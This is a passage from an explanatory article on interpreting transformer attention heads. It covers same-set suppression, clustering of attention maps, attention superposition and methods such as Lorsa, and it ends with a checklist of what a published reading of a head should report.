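In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights have transformed them, and after subtracting the averages over countries and cities, the similarity is −0.47. The corresponding similarity between a country and cities elsewhere is close to zero. So the head lowers the logits of the country's own cities and doesn't seem to raise those of foreign cities. The softmax then shifts attention to the remaining tokens. If four cities have a logit of −2 and the foreign one has 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention among the five and each of the others gets 9%.

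Luger and colleagues call this *same-set suppression*, and the evidence for it on the constructed sentences is strong. The evidence from ordinary text is much less clear. Some of the head's examples have nothing to do with places, and others show attention between places in the same region with no odd one out. The 98% measures how reliably the head behaves this way in sentences where the behaviour applies, not how much of the head's attention it explains.

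#### A match that the token labels hide

One of the stranger examples comes from a text about a trip to Zambia. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the same head gives 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature analysis showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places in the same text:

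| Place that attends | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit same-set suppression. But 0.27 is also far below 0.87, so being a different country can't fully explain why "Ivory" attends so strongly.

The word "a" has no connection with Zambia, so the feature there must have come from elsewhere. The only earlier token related to the country was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. HeadVis can rank all heads by their attention on a chosen pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues used this ranking to find an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes the same Zambian features at "a". The later head then matches those features. The researchers don't report removing the earlier head to confirm this chain.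 The later head's map labels the bright column "a", but that word alone doesn't explain the column.

### Sorting maps by appearance

Browsing attention maps takes too long for models with thousands of heads, so several projects sort the maps automatically. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* runs varied texts through several models and describes each map with a set of hand-designed numerical features. After PCA, each map is a point and each head is a cloud of points, one for each text. The distance between two clouds measures how similar the heads' maps are, and the project uses it to place similar heads near each other on a chart. Comparing clouds is more reliable than comparing single maps, because two heads can look alike on one text and different on the next. Users can look up known classes of heads, but the project's website gives no figures for how often neighbouring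 heads have the same function.

Katzy and colleagues let a vision model, AP-MAE, learn the features. It learns by filling in the missing squares of 256-token attention maps from StarCoder2, with half of each map hidden. The maps had to be on a logarithmic scale, because the reconstructed squares came out corrupted with raw weights. On maps from a StarCoder2 size it hadn't trained on, AP-MAE's reconstruction error was 7% to 40% higher than that of a version trained on that size. Similar shapes evidently recur across the three StarCoder2 sizes, though these all belong to one model family and the maps come from code.

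Katzy and colleagues tested whether the shape of attention maps predicts whether StarCoder2 will complete a piece of Java code correctly. They sorted each head's maps into clusters, then trained a classifier to predict correctness from the clusters. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50%. The classifier reached 55% to 60% for variable names, strings and true/false values, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model. The maps' appearance therefore helps somewhat to predict correctness, but this needn't reflect what the heads do, because unusual code could both change the maps and be harder to complete.

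They also zeroed the heads that mattered most to the classifier. On line endings, they tested 1,000 completions that the largest model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Zeroing a few heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers, but zeroing too many made every answer wrong. The gain appeared whether they removed heads whose patterns predicted correct answers or heads whose patterns predicted wrong ones, so the classifier didn't identify which heads were harmful. The equal mix of right and wrong answers also makes the gain look larger than it would be for a model that is usually right. Suppose the 271 came from fixing 300 wrong answers and breaking 29 right ones. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same rates would fix 30 answers in every 1,000 and break 26.

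None of this shows that two heads with similar maps do the same job, since Katzy and colleagues clustered each head's maps separately. They describe AP-MAE as a way to find patterns worth studying, not to explain them. Within a head, maps with a line in different positions were grouped together, but two maps with similar squares at different scales landed in different clusters. They attribute this to the vision model comparing whole images instead of their parts.

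Heads with similar maps can produce different outputs, as with GPT-2's negative heads. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all heads in BERT's last layer have similar columns at full stops and commas. They then compared each head's outputs across tokens by taking the dot product of every pair of output vectors. In most heads, the most similar outputs belonged to tokens fairly close together, but head 8 gave similar outputs for identical words across the whole text. Such differences could come from the value vectors or from the faint entries between the columns. The study didn't remove any heads, so it doesn't show whether the differences affect BERT's predictions.

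Heads can also be compared by their weights, without attention maps. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measure the overlap between the directions that two heads read or write. In GPT-2 small, this reproduced the known connections between heads in the "Mary and John" circuit more clearly than an older measure. Comparing weights doesn't depend on the choice of texts, but it can't show how often a head uses a connection.

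### Whether a head is the right unit

All these methods assume that a single head is a sensible thing to describe. That assumption fails if one head has several behaviours. It also fails if one behaviour is spread over several heads, which researchers call *attention superposition*. Luger and colleagues point out that the first can happen without the second. A head writes a vector with many dimensions, so it can put line widths in one direction and years in another, and later parts of the model can tell them apart without using the output of other heads.

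He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to split attention into smaller pieces. Their method, Lorsa, trains a substitute for a whole attention layer. In Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads of a layer with about 6,000 units, of which only 64 are active at any token. Each unit can write in only one direction, so a single number describes its output, and that number is a sum of attention weights times values:

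$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A(i,j)\, v_j$$

The terms of this sum can be plotted like a row of an attention map, with the contribution of each token already included.

At the end of "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B retrieve information from the "36". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. An ordinary attention map is coarser and might show one bright entry at "36" without separating the three facts retrieved from it.

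He et al. report that about 25% of the learned units are spread over several of the original heads. For example, one unit in Pythia-160M handles induction for the word "you" and is spread almost equally over heads 0 and 7 of layer 5.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues got a similar result with a different method in *Progress on Attention*. They trained 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and let each feature use its own weighted mix of the attention maps in a layer. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. Some unrestricted features attended to the current token and, with a negative weight, to the previous one, which no ordinary attention map can show. Jermyn and colleagues call these results preliminary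 and the comparison a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition.

This evidence is not conclusive. Luger and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jermyn's, wrote in 2026 that they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The "you" unit doesn't meet this standard, because each of its two heads performs recognisable induction on its own. The unit could be just part of what two ordinary induction heads do.

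The learned units can also be too small. An induction head can copy many different words, which takes many output directions. Lorsa gives each unit only one, so it splits this copying into separate units for "you", for "ve", for last names and for abbreviations. Luger and colleagues think such behaviours may be better understood whole, and suspect that this is true of their answer head. Lorsa's units also aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 share their query and key weights. Most of the units it learns are inactive.

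Jermyn and colleagues' features also don't explain why a head attends where it does, because they reuse the model's existing attention maps. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for one pair of tokens at a time, by looking for the few directions in the two tokens' vectors that cause the attention between them. The circuits traced this way are specific to a prompt. For most readers, the head is still the practical unit, because every model comes with heads, while the finer pieces have to be trained first and depend on how someone designed the training.

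### What to report

A claim that a head attends from split years to their first digit can fail in two ways: the head may not do this consistently, or the pattern may account for little of the head's strong attention. Suppose the head attends this way for 985 of 1,000 years, but years make up only 200 of its 500 strongest entries in ordinary text. The claim then holds for 98.5% of years but covers only 40% of the strongest entries. Luger and colleagues' 98% for foreign cities measures consistency, and readers need the coverage figure as well.

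Kissane and colleagues examined a feature that predicts "board" by induction, checking both when it activated and when it didn't. Its strong activations nearly always came from the right pattern. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive. They read all 68, and "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in each, often because another token was a better match.

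*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measures how much of a whole head's behaviour known templates explain. It samples tokens in context and checks whether the most-attended token, the current token and the next token fit a template. By the end of training, the templates explained almost everything the heads did, in some cases only after manual inspection. According to the paper, a missing template could still explain the rest.

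The model also belongs in the claim. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott argues that it isn't even clear what it means for two models to have the same circuit, so a finding about one head in GPT-2 small doesn't automatically say anything about Llama. A reader can judge a published reading if it gives:

- the exact model, the layer and head, and whether their numbering starts at 0
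- the source, number and length of the texts, with the actual tokens and whether a BOS token came first
- how many heads the search covered, which score picked this one, and its score on texts that played no part in the choice
- whether the examples are the strongest ones, a random sample or a sample across the whole range
- the attention that an even spread would give, the share held by sinks, and any rescaling or deleted columns
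- how often the head follows the rule when it applies, and how much of its attention the rule explains
- the edits that could have proved the reading wrong, and what happened to the map
- what the head copies, and how the output changed after blocking the entry or removing the head, compared with a control
- the exceptions, including any other behaviour of the head, even if nobody can explain it yet
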